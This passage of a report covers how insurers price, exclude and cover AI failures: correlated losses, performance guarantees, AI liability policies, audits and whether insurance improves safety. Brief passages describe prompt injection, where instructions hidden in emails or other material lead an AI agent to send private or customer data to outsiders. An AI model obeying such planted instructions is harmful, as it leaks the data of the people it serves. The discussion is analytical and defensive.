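Real AI losses probably lie between these extremes, because businesses that use the same model give it different instructions and jobs. But even if only one-tenth of each customer's risk comes from a shared fault and the rest is independent, the standard deviation is still about $32 million, ten times the figure for fully independent risks.

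Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The faulty brake parts are a milder case because, although they might injure hundreds of people, all the claims would be against one manufacturer, whose policy has an aggregate limit. An insurer can choose that limit in advance, but it may not know how many of its customers rely on the same AI model.

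### Pricing an unknown probability

The arithmetic so far assumed that the insurer knew the 1 percent figure. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) examined how insurance professionals price risks. The professionals wanted higher premiums when the probability was uncertain than when it was well established, even if the best estimate was the same. The risks were hypothetical, and no rival insurer was offering a lower price. The answers also suggest expensive cover more than no cover, although the result is the same if no customer will pay the price.

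Such caution can be rational. Suppose the insurer with 1,000 policies thinks the yearly chance of a loss is equally likely to be 0.2 percent or 1.8 percent. Its best estimate is still 1 percent and its expected cost is still $10 million, but it will pay about $2 million a year if the lower figure is right and about $18 million if the higher one is. The standard deviation rises from $3.1 million to $8.6 million, even though no accident causes another, because the insurer has used the same estimate for every customer and any error in it affects all 1,000 policies.

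Competition makes underestimating a risk more expensive. Suppose the true chance of a $1 million claim in a given year is 1 percent, and three insurers estimate it at 0.5, 1 and 2 percent. The first can offer cover for about $5,000, half of what the second would charge. It wins most of the customers and loses an average of $5,000 a year on each. An insurer that knows this has a reason to raise its estimate, or to wait until the true figure is clear from other companies' claims.

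But an insurer that excludes AI while it waits collects no claims data on AI losses, just as a vendor collects none on losses it disclaims. If most insurers exclude AI, the probability of such losses could stay unknown for a long time.

### The precedent of cyber insurance

Insurers faced a similar problem with computer attacks. Ordinary property and liability policies contained little about hacking, and some customers successfully argued that this left them covered. Insurers called these losses "silent cyber". The best-known dispute followed the NotPetya attack of 2017, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and disabled thousands of computers at the drug maker Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers relied on an exclusion for acts of war, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023.

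Insurers responded with clearer exclusions and sold cyber cover separately. In 2020, Lloyd's began requiring its underwriters to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. An exclusion under such a rule may show only that the insurer wants to cover the risk in a different policy, at a separate price.

NotPetya also resembled the shared fault in the calculation, since one piece of software harmed many companies within days. Insurers kept selling cyber cover, so the danger of a correlated loss did not make the whole risk uninsurable. They could limit how much they sold and exclude the worst events.

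The comparison with AI is imperfect because customers could already buy cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber losses from the standard CGL policy. In 2026, Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI insurance for contractors among policies whose forms insurers had filed with the states, although some specialist companies sell AI cover elsewhere. A builder whose policy now excludes AI may have trouble replacing the protection.

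AI is also harder to separate from everything else a business does. An investigator can usually tell whether a hacker caused a loss, but an AI-assisted estimate may be one of many things that went into a building. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said it would be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of many ordinary losses, and warned that excluding it would lead to disputes and gaps in cover. Marsh arranges insurance for businesses and has an interest in broad policies, but the examples of the vision system and the reviewed drawing suggest that Studer is right about the disputes.

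### Reading an exclusion as evidence

An AI exclusion suggests that the insurer doesn't know what to charge, or that the price would be more than customers would pay. High risk alone is a poor explanation, because insurers cover plenty of things that go wrong often, such as delivery vans, and charge accordingly. If an insurer were confident that AI would cause a claim for one customer in ten, it could set a premium to match.

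Fear of correlated losses would explain why Chubb singles out widespread incidents. It explains the ISO forms less well, because they would exclude the retailer's "Dry by dinner" claim, which affects one shop and costs $160,000.

Insurers seem to have treated AI exclusions much like any other new exclusion. In Insuraviews' filing data, about 40 percent of generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's main policy has run out. Its presenters saw this as a sign of the same fear and concluded that insurers were protecting themselves against the largest claims first. But those policies also account for about 40 percent of all the exclusions in its breakdown by type of insurance, including those for chemicals and human trafficking.

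The wish to sell separate AI cover may become a stronger reason for insurers to exclude AI in future. So far, PYMNTS names Munich Re and several start-ups as sellers of standalone AI policies, not the large insurers that filed the best-known exclusions. An insurer gains little by pushing its customers towards a competitor, unless it plans to enter the market later.

Insurers' lack of information about their customers best explains the ISO forms. The forms exclude large and small losses alike and treat careful and careless users the same, as one would expect from insurers that can't tell them apart. Insuraviews expects some insurers to restore cover for customers who disclose their use of AI and allow audits. If that happens while the models stay the same, it would be good evidence that insurers had excluded AI because they lacked this information, and not simply because they judged the technology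 too dangerous.

The number of filings is weaker evidence than it seems. Seven insurers account for over 60 percent of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews counted, and most of the wording follows ISO's. Thousands of filings may therefore reflect a few decisions, several of them by companies that simply wanted the same option as their rivals.

Attaching an exclusion reveals more than filing one, because the insurer can lose business. McMullin expects some insurers to hesitate because a customer who dislikes the exclusion can look for another policy. Knowing which customers get the exclusion would help most. If an insurer attaches CG 40 47 to the policy of a manufacturer that uses a model to design brake parts, but not to that of a florist who uses the same model to write advertisements, it has made a judgement about where AI is dangerous. If it attaches the form to both policies,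 it probably hasn't asked how either business uses AI.

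## Insurance policies written to cover AI failures

An insurer that sells affirmative AI cover must learn how its customers use AI before it can set a price. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, began in 2018 with a policy for a fraud-detection model. Few customers bought its product, aiSure, at first, according to Banham's *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (2022). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), by Leung, Zhang and colleagues, lists 14 products and endorsements that expressly cover some AI failures.

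These policies take three forms. A performance guarantee pays when a model's measured error rate is worse than the rate its seller promised. Liability cover pays when someone outside the insured company claims that the company's AI harmed them. The third form adds AI wording to a cyber or errors and omissions (E&O) policy, so that the insurer can't refuse an otherwise covered claim just because AI was involved.

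### A guarantee on an error rate

Suppose a vendor sells hospitals a model that reads doctors' notes and assigns a billing code to each visit. One hospital uses it for 100,000 visits a year. The vendor promises that no more than 2 percent of the codes will be wrong, and agrees to pay $200 for each error above that, which is roughly what it costs to correct a rejected bill. If an audit finds an error rate of 3 percent, the vendor owes the hospital:

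100,000 × (0.03 − 0.02) × $200 = $200,000

A policy such as aiSure reimburses the vendor for that payment. The hospital doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless, because the measured error rate determines whether the vendor owes the payment. The hospital still bears the cost of the first 2,000 errors, or $400,000, which works much like a deductible.

Before offering cover, Munich Re checks how the vendor built the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data or poor monitoring. It then uses the model's past results to estimate how likely the model is to miss the target, as Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Prosiegel (2023), in *Insuring AI*, adds that the company reviews stress tests and checks how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. The billing vendor would therefore need many records of past visits that show both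 the model's code and the correct one. Munich Re charges a lower premium for a model that performs better and more consistently.

The insurer Mosaic sells guarantees of this kind with Munich Re and covers up to €15 million. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives some possible targets, such as valuing a property within 10 percent of its sale price or catching 98 percent of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic writes the target into the policy, and existing data on predictions and outcomes show whether the model meets it.

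Chance alone costs the insurer little on a guarantee this size. If the billing model's true error rate is exactly 2 percent, the number of errors in 100,000 visits will usually fall within about 90 of the expected 2,000. Payouts caused by chance would average about $3,500 a year. A rise in the error rate itself is a bigger risk for the insurer. If it estimates a 5 percent chance that the rate will climb to 3 percent, its expected cost increases by $10,000.

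Munich Re also insures companies against failures of models they use themselves. In its example, a regional bank replaces its property valuers with its own AI model. Munich Re pays for the bank's loss if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. That condition is harder to apply than an error rate, since two valuers can disagree about the same house.

### When the data or the use changes

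A model's error rate can rise even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose the billing model miscodes 1 percent of routine visits and 11 percent of operations. If operations make up a tenth of the hospital's visits, the overall error rate is 2 percent. If the hospital then opens a surgical wing and operations rise to a fifth of visits, the error rate rises to 3 percent. The vendor then owes $200,000, even though the model is as accurate as before on both routine visits and operations.

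Prosiegel calls a change in the mix of inputs "covariate shift". Concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same input, as when health insurers revise their billing rules and a code that was correct last year is now wrong.

A change in the mix of visits can also hide a fault. If operations fall to 5 percent of visits while their error rate rises from 11 to 20 percent, the overall rate is 1.95 percent and the vendor owes nothing. The contract could set separate targets for operations and routine visits, but each would be measured on fewer cases, so chance would affect the results more.

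Insurers protect themselves with exclusions. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) sets out an early version of a guarantee from Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses and insures AI. The guarantee excludes failures when the customer's data are incomplete or misleading compared with the data Armilla tested, or when the customer uses the model for something Armilla didn't assess. It also excludes failures that result from outages, attacks or the vendor's own changes to the model. The hospital with the new surgical wing could expect a dispute over whether Armilla's test data had included enough operations.

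The sample limits payment to the annual cost of the model, with no deductible, for a premium of 3 to 5 percent of that cost. A hospital that pays $200,000 a year for its model would pay $6,000 to $10,000 for up to $200,000 of cover. Unless Armilla and its insurers planned to lose money, they must have expected to pay out less than 3 to 5 percent of the limit in an average year. The assessment cost another $10,000 to $20,000, more than the hospital's premium, but one assessment could serve every customer of the same model.

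This warranty's limit is about the same as the twelve-month cap in the large vendors' contracts, so it would not have been enough to cover the animal feed company's $5 million loss. But the customer can collect without showing that the vendor broke any other promise. The customer must first tell the vendor about the failure and give it time to fix the model.

Generative models are harder to guarantee because many of their answers are not clearly right or wrong. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* therefore ties the evaluation to a single task and calls for the developer to restrict the topics and format of users' questions. The insurer and developer also have to agree in advance on what counts as false. A chatbot that answers questions about one bank's mortgage products might qualify, but a general assistant for all the bank's staff would be very difficult to test.

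### Liability cover for claims by others

Armilla has sold AI liability insurance since April 2025. It is a managing general agent, which means it designs and sells policies on behalf of the insurers that pay the claims. Its insurers are Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex, through the Lloyd's market. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives limits of up to $25 million per customer and $5 million per model. The policy covers defamatory output, leaks of private data, mistakes by AI agents, damage to other people's property, and financial losses that an AI system's errors cause other people. It also covers the cost of some regulatory investigations.

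Applicants go through a technical review of each AI system. Armilla includes a certification and a risk report with every policy, and had carried out more than 500 evaluations by January (Armilla, 2026). For some systems, the liability policy also sets a measured target called a "Model Metric", such as the accuracy of a purchasing agent's orders. In one of Armilla's illustrative claims, the agent's accuracy falls below the target, it sends orders to the wrong suppliers, and the policy pays for the clients' extra costs.

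In another of its examples, which resembles the Air Canada case on a larger scale, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist, and customers bring a class action. With a $1.2 million settlement, $300,000 in defence costs and a $50,000 deductible, the insurers would pay $1.45 million.

The feed company would recover much more under this policy than under its vendor's contract, but it would still bear most of its loss. Its insurers might pay the $2.1 million it owed farmers for their poisoned sheep, less the deductible, because that was a claim by others. The vendor would pay at most $200,000. Liability insurance does not normally cover the company's own losses, which were the $1.4 million it spent on recalling and destroying feed and the $1.5 million in lost profit.

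Even the payment for the sheep might be disputed. They count as property, and Armilla describes its property cover as being for damage from an "underperforming" system. If testing had shown that the model got one in 200 such questions wrong, a single wrong answer about copper would be roughly the expected performance. Whether one bad answer is enough for a claim would depend on the wording of the issued policy. A buyer should ask about this first, because most AI disasters will probably start with a system that passed its tests.

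HSB, an American insurer owned by Munich Re, launched a simpler product for small and midsized businesses in March 2026. It covers the three kinds of harm from AI, including bodily injury, that the broadest ISO form removes from ordinary liability policies, so a business can buy back the cover its usual insurer has removed. The hardware retailer whose chatbot gave the dangerous drain advice would want this cover.

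The retailer might not get enough cover. Insurers that sell the product in partnership with HSB can decide for themselves whether to accept a customer for limits up to $100,000, according to Jones in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. At that limit, the retailer would still owe $800,000 of the family's $900,000. Small limits do let an insurer skip a technical review, though. An assessment at Armilla's 2024 price would cost 10 to 20 percent of a $100,000 policy's limit.

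### Audits as an entry test

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) builds its product around an audit. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas, such as security, reliability and data privacy, and outside auditors check whether a company meets them. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cautions that a certificate's value will depend on how AIUC runs the standard and whether buyers accept it.

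ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents for jobs such as customer support, was the first company with a live insurance policy backed by the AIUC-1 standard. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulations of failures seen in real AI systems, including hallucinations and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads (Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*).

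An agent that passed 5,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.06 percent. ElevenLabs has more than three million agents in use. If each took one call a day, that rate would mean about 1,800 failures daily. The simulations are deliberately difficult, so agents may fail less often on ordinary calls, but they could also fail in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

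AIUC has a reason to set a demanding standard, which should reduce claims, but an easier one would let more companies buy a policy. Comparing claims against certified and uncertified agents would help show which consideration has mattered more, but there are too few policies for that yet.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to keep testing after the policy begins. It plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). The $10 million would pay for ten losses of $1 million, so Harbor would need backing from larger insurers to offer limits like Armilla's.

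| Product | What leads to a payment | Published limit | What the insurer examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure guarantee sold by Mosaic | The model misses an agreed target | €15 million | Past predictions and their real outcomes |
| Armilla warranty (2024 sample) | The model misses the performance or fairness level in its assessment | Annual cost of the model | Armilla's own tests of the model |
| Armilla liability | A claim by others over AI errors, output or agents | $25 million per customer, $5 million per model | A technical review of each system |
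| AIUC liability | A claim over what an AI agent did | $50 million | An audit against AIUC-1 |

The AIUC limit comes from Leung and colleagues.

### AI wording in cyber and E&O policies

Adding AI coverage to a business's existing policy is cheaper than either of the other designs, but the insurer learns less about the model. DAC Beachcroft suggested that insurers ask applicants that use AI who checks the output, what training staff receive, whether clients agreed to the use of their confidential data, and how contracts divide the risk, but it did not suggest asking how often the model is wrong.

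Cyber insurers have long asked about defences such as login checks and software updates, but these do little to prevent a chatbot's mistakes. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that Erin Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them. Kenneally has a commercial interest in that result, because her company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk, and her sample excludes incidents that nobody reported.

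The insurer Coalition added AI wording to its standard cyber policy in 2025 and announced a separate endorsement for deepfakes that December. Suppose criminals imitate a finance director's voice and persuade an employee to transfer $400,000. Leung and colleagues explain that the endorsement may cover the cost of responding to the deepfake, but whether the company recovers the money still depends on its crime insurance. Chubb tells buyers to check whether a synthetic voice counts as an "instruction" under a crime policy.

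Technology E&O suits AI vendors better because it can cover a customer's financial loss from a model's errors, depending on the wording (Relm Insurance's *Tech E&O for AI Products*). But like many cyber policies, it often excludes liability a company takes on by contract, according to Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance*. An E&O insurer might therefore refuse to pay for the billing vendor's promise of $200 per excess error. A performance guarantee insures that promise, which helps explain why Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* describes the product as an addition to cyber and E&O cover.

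When a company has several policies, each insurer may expect another to pay. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an AI agent send customer files to a stranger, one insurer might treat the loss as an AI failure and another as a cyberattack. In February 2026, Armilla and Chaucer introduced Vanguard AI, a package that combines AI liability, cyber, and errors and omissions (E&O) coverage. Armilla says it has set rules for dividing a loss among these coverages. This should shorten the customer's wait for insurers to agree, though it doesn't make the AI safer.

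### Setting a price with little claims history

Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Thaler (2025) that the company can price AI risk without years of claims data because it can estimate the probability that a model will fail. That is reasonable for a guarantee, where the error rate determines the payment, but incomplete for liability insurance, since most errors never lead to a claim.

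Take a retailer whose chatbot answers 400,000 questions a year. The insurer tests it on 2,000 typical questions and finds ten wrong answers, an error rate of 0.5 percent. It can then expect about 2,000 wrong answers a year. Suppose one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to a claim, and a claim costs $150,000 on average. The expected cost is:

2,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × $150,000 = $30,000

With only ten errors in the test, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.9 percent, which puts the expected cost between $15,000 and $54,000. The insurer can narrow that range by asking more questions, but this won't help it estimate the share of errors that lead to claims. The expected cost is $150,000 if one error in 2,000 leads to a claim and $6,000 if one in 50,000 does.

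Lawsuits provide some evidence about that share. Armilla keeps a database of AI litigation for brokers, and its underwriters combine risk data with the technical review when they set a price. But a lawsuit database does not include complaints that companies settle quietly, and it rarely shows how many harmless errors a system made for each one that reached court. The underwriter has to use judgement to estimate the rest, perhaps by comparing the chatbot with a call centre whose staff also give wrong answers.

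Insurers can limit their losses from underpricing AI risk by writing claims-made policies, which cover claims brought while the policy is in force, often including claims over earlier mistakes. Testudo began selling cover for generative AI in January 2026, using a policy that Big "I" had described before the launch as claims-made. With this kind of policy, the insurer learns fairly soon whether it charged too little and can raise the price at renewal, rather than finding out ten years later that an old policy must pay for injuries caused by a chatbot.

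Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, put the uncertainty directly into the price. In their model of a medical diagnosis system:

total loss = number of users × (loss per user from errors + loss per user from unpredictable behaviour)

The developer can reduce the loss from errors by collecting more training data, but cannot eliminate it. Nobody can control the unpredictable behaviour, but people should understand it better over time, which can lower the premium. For 50,000 patients, an allowance of $3 per patient for errors and $2 for unpredictable behaviour gives an expected loss of $250,000. If experience later reduces the allowance for unpredictable behaviour to 50 cents, the expected loss falls to $175,000.

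The number of users matters because software repeats its mistakes quickly. Ge and Zhu cite a comparison in which an AI system read a scan in 0.744 minutes and a doctor took 3.623 minutes. At the same error rate, ten such systems could misdiagnose almost 50 times as many patients as one doctor over the same period.

Their model also assumes that the insurer cannot see how hard the developer works to reduce errors, so the insurer may leave part of each loss with the developer. Hidden effort also led Cooper and Ross to recommend partial warranties. Less realistically, the model assumes that the insurer knows the probability distribution of the unpredictable losses.

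### What a premium reveals about quality

Unlike the insurers in Grossman's burglar-alarm example, AI insurers that test each model could charge prices from which buyers can learn something about the model's quality. If two billing vendors buy the same guarantee and one pays twice as much, the insurer evidently trusts that vendor's model less.

The best-known test of this idea comes from directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. In a 2000 study, the accounting scholar John Core examined the premiums paid by Canadian companies, which had to disclose them. Companies with weaker governance by the usual measures, such as the make-up of the board, tended to pay more. So did companies that gave their chief executives unusually high pay. Insurers were apparently charging more for weak governance, which shareholders would want to know about.

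This is encouraging, but investors could also observe much of what Core measured, so the study does not show that insurers knew far more than a careful analyst. AI insurance also differs from D&O insurance. D&O insurers could learn from many years of lawsuits which companies got into trouble. And AI insurers do not generally publish what each customer pays, so a hospital may learn that its vendor has a guarantee without learning whether the insurer charged $5,000 or $50,000 for it.

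A guarantee can mislead a hospital that doesn't know the premium. A vendor whose model miscodes 8 percent of visits could probably cheaply insure a promise to keep errors under 10 percent, and then advertise an "insured" product. The hospital needs to know the promised error rate, the payment for each excess error and, ideally, the premium. It also needs to know the coverage limit, because a generous target with a tiny limit puts very little of the insurer's money at risk.

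### Which failures insurers accept

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older policies and exclusions. Of the 461 combinations on which insurers had taken a visible position, 53 percent were affirmative cover. The researchers counted a failure as covered if the insurer's public material named it, so they treat that share as an upper limit. Nine products claimed to cover intellectual property infringement and eight claimed to cover hallucinations. None claimed to cover false statements to investors about a company's AI or employees' use of AI without their company's permission ("shadow AI").

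The covered failures tend to be ones that an insurer can count. Munich Re considers AI insurance suited to frequent events that each cost little. Wrong billing codes are a good example, since a hospital produces thousands of them a year and the insurer soon learns whether its estimate was right. Liability policies also cover defamation and property damage, which are neither frequent nor easy to predict from a test. For these, the insurer relies more on the policy limit, and Armilla's cap of $5 million per model keeps one bad system from using up the whole $25 million.

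Independence is more doubtful. Leung and colleagues rate hallucinations as independent enough to insure. They treat the failure of a model shared by many companies as a separate risk, and no product they examined covers it across all those companies. That division works while the underlying model stays the same. If its developer releases an update that makes it hallucinate twice as often, every product built on it gets worse on the same day, and the insured losses from those hallucinations become correlated.

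To prepare for this, Munich Re proposes to pause the guarantee or the insurance for applications that run on another company's model when it expects or detects a serious decline in that model. It could also loosen the target or charge more. If one update left 400 hospitals each with the $200,000 claim from the earlier example, they would be owed $80 million in total, and a timely pause could spare the insurer much of that. The vendors would still owe the hospitals if only the insurance were paused, but if the guarantee were paused too, the hospitals would bear the loss themselves.

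Insurers also have trouble with losses that the customer's own choices made likely. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receives material from strangers and can send messages to the outside world. An instruction hidden in that material could make the agent send out the private data. Leung and colleagues found no product that clearly covered or excluded this combination, and they recommend removing one of the three abilities before looking for insurance. An agent that sorts a company's invoices, for example, can usually do its job without permission to email anyone.

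## Whether indemnities and insurance make firms more careful

To qualify for insurance, a company might take away its agent's email access, which makes it safer. Once insured, it might also stop checking the agent's work because the insurer would pay for the mistakes, which makes it less safe. The policy's overall effect on harm depends on which change has the larger effect.

Suppose a retailer's chatbot has a 1 percent chance of injuring someone each year. Once insured, the retailer stops reading the chat logs, and the chance rises to 1.5 percent. The insurer also makes the retailer block questions about mixing chemicals. If the block lowers the chance to 0.7 percent, the insurance has reduced harm despite the moral hazard. If it lowers the chance only to 1.2 percent, it offsets part of the increase, but the public would have been safer without the insurance.

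A copyright indemnity gives customers less reason to worry about copying, so it reduces copying overall only if the vendor's filters and conditions prevent more copying than the indemnity encourages.

### Insurers as private regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can regulate safety, and sometimes do it better than governments. A shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, explains why insurers have an incentive to do so. Once a customer has paid the premium, every loss the customer avoids saves the insurer money. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, cut premiums by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals.

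Insurers can also be more flexible than a government agency, which has to decide whether to require a precaution of everyone. An insurer can offer a discount and let each customer decide whether the precaution is worth the cost. Car insurers, for example, often take 20 percent off the premium for owners who install LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. LoJack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so without a discount owners have too little reason to buy it.

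Ben-Shahar and Logue's discussion of defective products is the most relevant to AI. A health insurer pays when a dangerous product injures a customer, but it doesn't ask which products its customers own, so it can't reward them for choosing safe ones. A manufacturer's liability insurer does ask about designs, quality controls, suppliers and sales. By the same reasoning, an insurer that covers an AI vendor should learn more about the model than one that covers a florist who uses it.

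Their best evidence comes from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays US employees for injuries at work regardless of fault. Employers with more claims pay higher premiums, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers liable and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. But technology also improved over those years, so it's unclear how much of the fall was due to insurers.

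### Why insurers may only limit the damage

In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff list seven ways liability insurers can influence their customers, including pricing, contract design, research and work with public regulators. The list doesn't show that insurers use these tools, or that the tools do more than offset moral hazard. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers rarely reduce losses below what they would have been without insurance.

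A retailer that pays a deductible, such as the first $50,000 of each claim, has some reason to be careful. But Trout reports that Abraham and Schwarcz see a deductible as a lack of insurance, not as a way for insurers to make customers safer. The retailer would have at least as much reason to be careful if it had no policy. Trout thinks this view underrates deductibles, because even a small one can change behaviour a good deal.

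Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. Suppose an insurer spends $200,000 finding out how to make retail chatbots safer, and its customers' claims fall. A rival that spent nothing on the research can win those customers the following year by charging a lower premium.

Studies of other kinds of insurance give some support to the sceptics. According to Trout's review, Cohen and Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance led to moral hazard among drivers. Baker and Griffith found that directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers often do little to prevent corporate misconduct. Talesh found that employment insurers mostly coach employers on avoiding lawsuits, which isn't the same as teaching them to treat staff fairly.

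### Trout's framework

Trout tries to predict when insurers will reduce harm and when they will add to it. He works for AIUC, which sells liability cover for AI agents, but he did the research before he joined, and AIUC did not fund it. He has also promoted AI insurance with two of the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

The first of the framework's two steps is to ask how careless firms would be without insurance. If a firm already took every precaution worth its cost, an insurer could not improve on those precautions, and moral hazard could only weaken them. Insurance can therefore reduce harm only where something else already makes firms too careless.

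Trout finds several such distortions among the companies that build the most advanced AI models:

- Safety research is expensive, and competitors can copy the results.
- Companies are racing for market share, which favours spending on new abilities over spending on safety.
- One company's accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation, but each company would prefer that the others pay to prevent it.
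- Young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect rare disasters.

A company that could not pay for the harm it caused, or that expected the government to rescue it, would also have too little reason to be careful.

Insurers are well placed to correct some of these distortions. An insurer that covers most of an industry benefits from safety research that all its customers can use. US car insurers jointly fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in a crash, which no single driver would pay for. Insurers also have to plan for rare disasters. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence.

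Accurate premiums would do little to slow the race for market share. If the premium equals the average amount a company would otherwise have paid for harm, the company faces roughly the same choice as before between safety and speed. To change that choice, insurers would have to do more than charge for the risk, for example by requiring safeguards, funding research or refusing to insure a reckless company.

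### Why Trout expects little from routine product failures

Trout expects much less benefit when the victim is the company's own customer, as in most routine product failures. Customers will pay more for a product that harms them less, so the seller has a reason to make it safe even if nobody sues.

Take a vendor with 300 customers like the animal feed company. Each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing $5 million because of a wrong answer, and each can recover at most $200,000 from the vendor. For $3 million a year, the vendor could run tests that halve the chance. This would prevent an average of $7.5 million in losses, but the vendor would save only:

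300 × 0.005 × $200,000 = $300,000

The reduction in liability alone would not justify running the tests, but they would also save each customer an average of $24,000 a year. If customers can see that the model is safer, the vendor could charge each of them $15,000 more and collect $4.5 million, enough to pay for the tests. In this case, competition for customers provides most of the incentive that would otherwise have to come from liability and insurance.

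The argument depends on customers being able to see the improvement, and Trout acknowledges that firms tend to take too little care when customers can't. A feed company is unlikely to know how often a model gives wrong answers about copper, because errors that cause a $5 million loss are rare and the company can't easily test for them. So AI insurance may be more useful for routine failures than Trout's general conclusion suggests.

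Trout has general doubts about insuring product failures, but he thinks insurers can help firms prove their quality through warranties and certificates, because an insurer that will have to pay for failures has a reason to check the product properly. For routine failures, the insurer's test results could therefore improve safety more than its payments do. AIUC sells roughly this service, so Trout's affiliation with it matters more here than it does for his doubts, which don't help AIUC's business.

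### When insurers make the effort

The second step asks whether insurers will do enough to outweigh moral hazard. Trout looks at the type of risk, policyholder, insurer and market.

Insurers make more effort when a single policy could cost them a lot. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. For small, frequent pollution, it seems to have helped a little at best and sometimes to have made firms less careful. Insurers do worse with risks such as asbestos, where victims sued decades after their exposure, because a higher premium comes too late to change the behaviour that caused the claims.

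Large business customers also get more help than small ones, since a safety inspection costs an insurer about the same whether the customer pays $2,000 or $2 million a year. Specialist insurers tend to do better than generalists. Mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, have the best record because their customers keep the savings from fewer accidents.

The effect of market structure is less clear. An insurer with no competitors keeps the benefits of its research. But where a company is liable only if it was negligent, courts often judge its conduct by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covers the whole industry might prefer not to discover a better safeguard, because every customer without it would look negligent. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better alongside strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was negligent.

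Most of today's AI policies don't meet these conditions. HSB's product for small businesses has modest limits, and its customers are expensive to inspect one by one. Armilla specialises in AI and reviews each system, which should help, but its $25 million limit is well below the level at which Trout's contacts say insurers are most attentive. A specialist may care more about a $25 million policy than a global insurer would.

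### What cyber insurers changed

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent because it also covers fast-changing software that insurers struggle to assess. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, conclude that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' risk, and expect the same with most kinds of AI. (Schwarcz also co-wrote the 2022 critique.)

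Insurers did get some controls adopted. Many require encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Trout adds endpoint detection, software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Some companies would probably have adopted it anyway as passwords became easier to steal, so insurers may deserve only part of the credit.

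Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best. Neither they nor Trout, in his reply to them, estimates how many attacks the required controls prevented. This is a serious gap in both arguments, because a control can become standard without making much difference, or have a real benefit that insurers fail to measure.

A simple comparison of insured and uninsured companies would not show whether insurance makes companies more careful, because careful companies may be more willing to buy insurance or find it easier to get. In a US car insurance study that Trout cites, the drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them, in return for a possible discount, were already safer than average. They then became 30 percent safer. Only this later improvement is evidence that monitoring worked. A study of cyber controls would also need to separate improvement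 from differences that already existed.

### Questionnaires, brokers and lawyers

Schwarcz and Wolff trace much of the failure to how insurers assess their customers. Insurers usually use long questionnaires, which often miss important technical details. For instance, a company might truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication when it does so for its email but not its backups.

Because insurers can learn so little about risk from the answers, they have mostly based premiums on a company's revenue or industry. Suppose two companies with the same revenue each pay $50,000 a year for cyber cover, and one of them spends $30,000 on better backups. If its premium stays at $50,000, most of the benefit goes to the insurer, which will pay less after an attack. The company might still want the backups to avoid days of disruption, but the insurance gives it no extra reason to buy them.

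Insurers could inspect their customers more closely, but customers who object might buy a cheaper policy elsewhere. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many insurers kept using questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients, and expect brokers and clients to press for light assessments of AI too.

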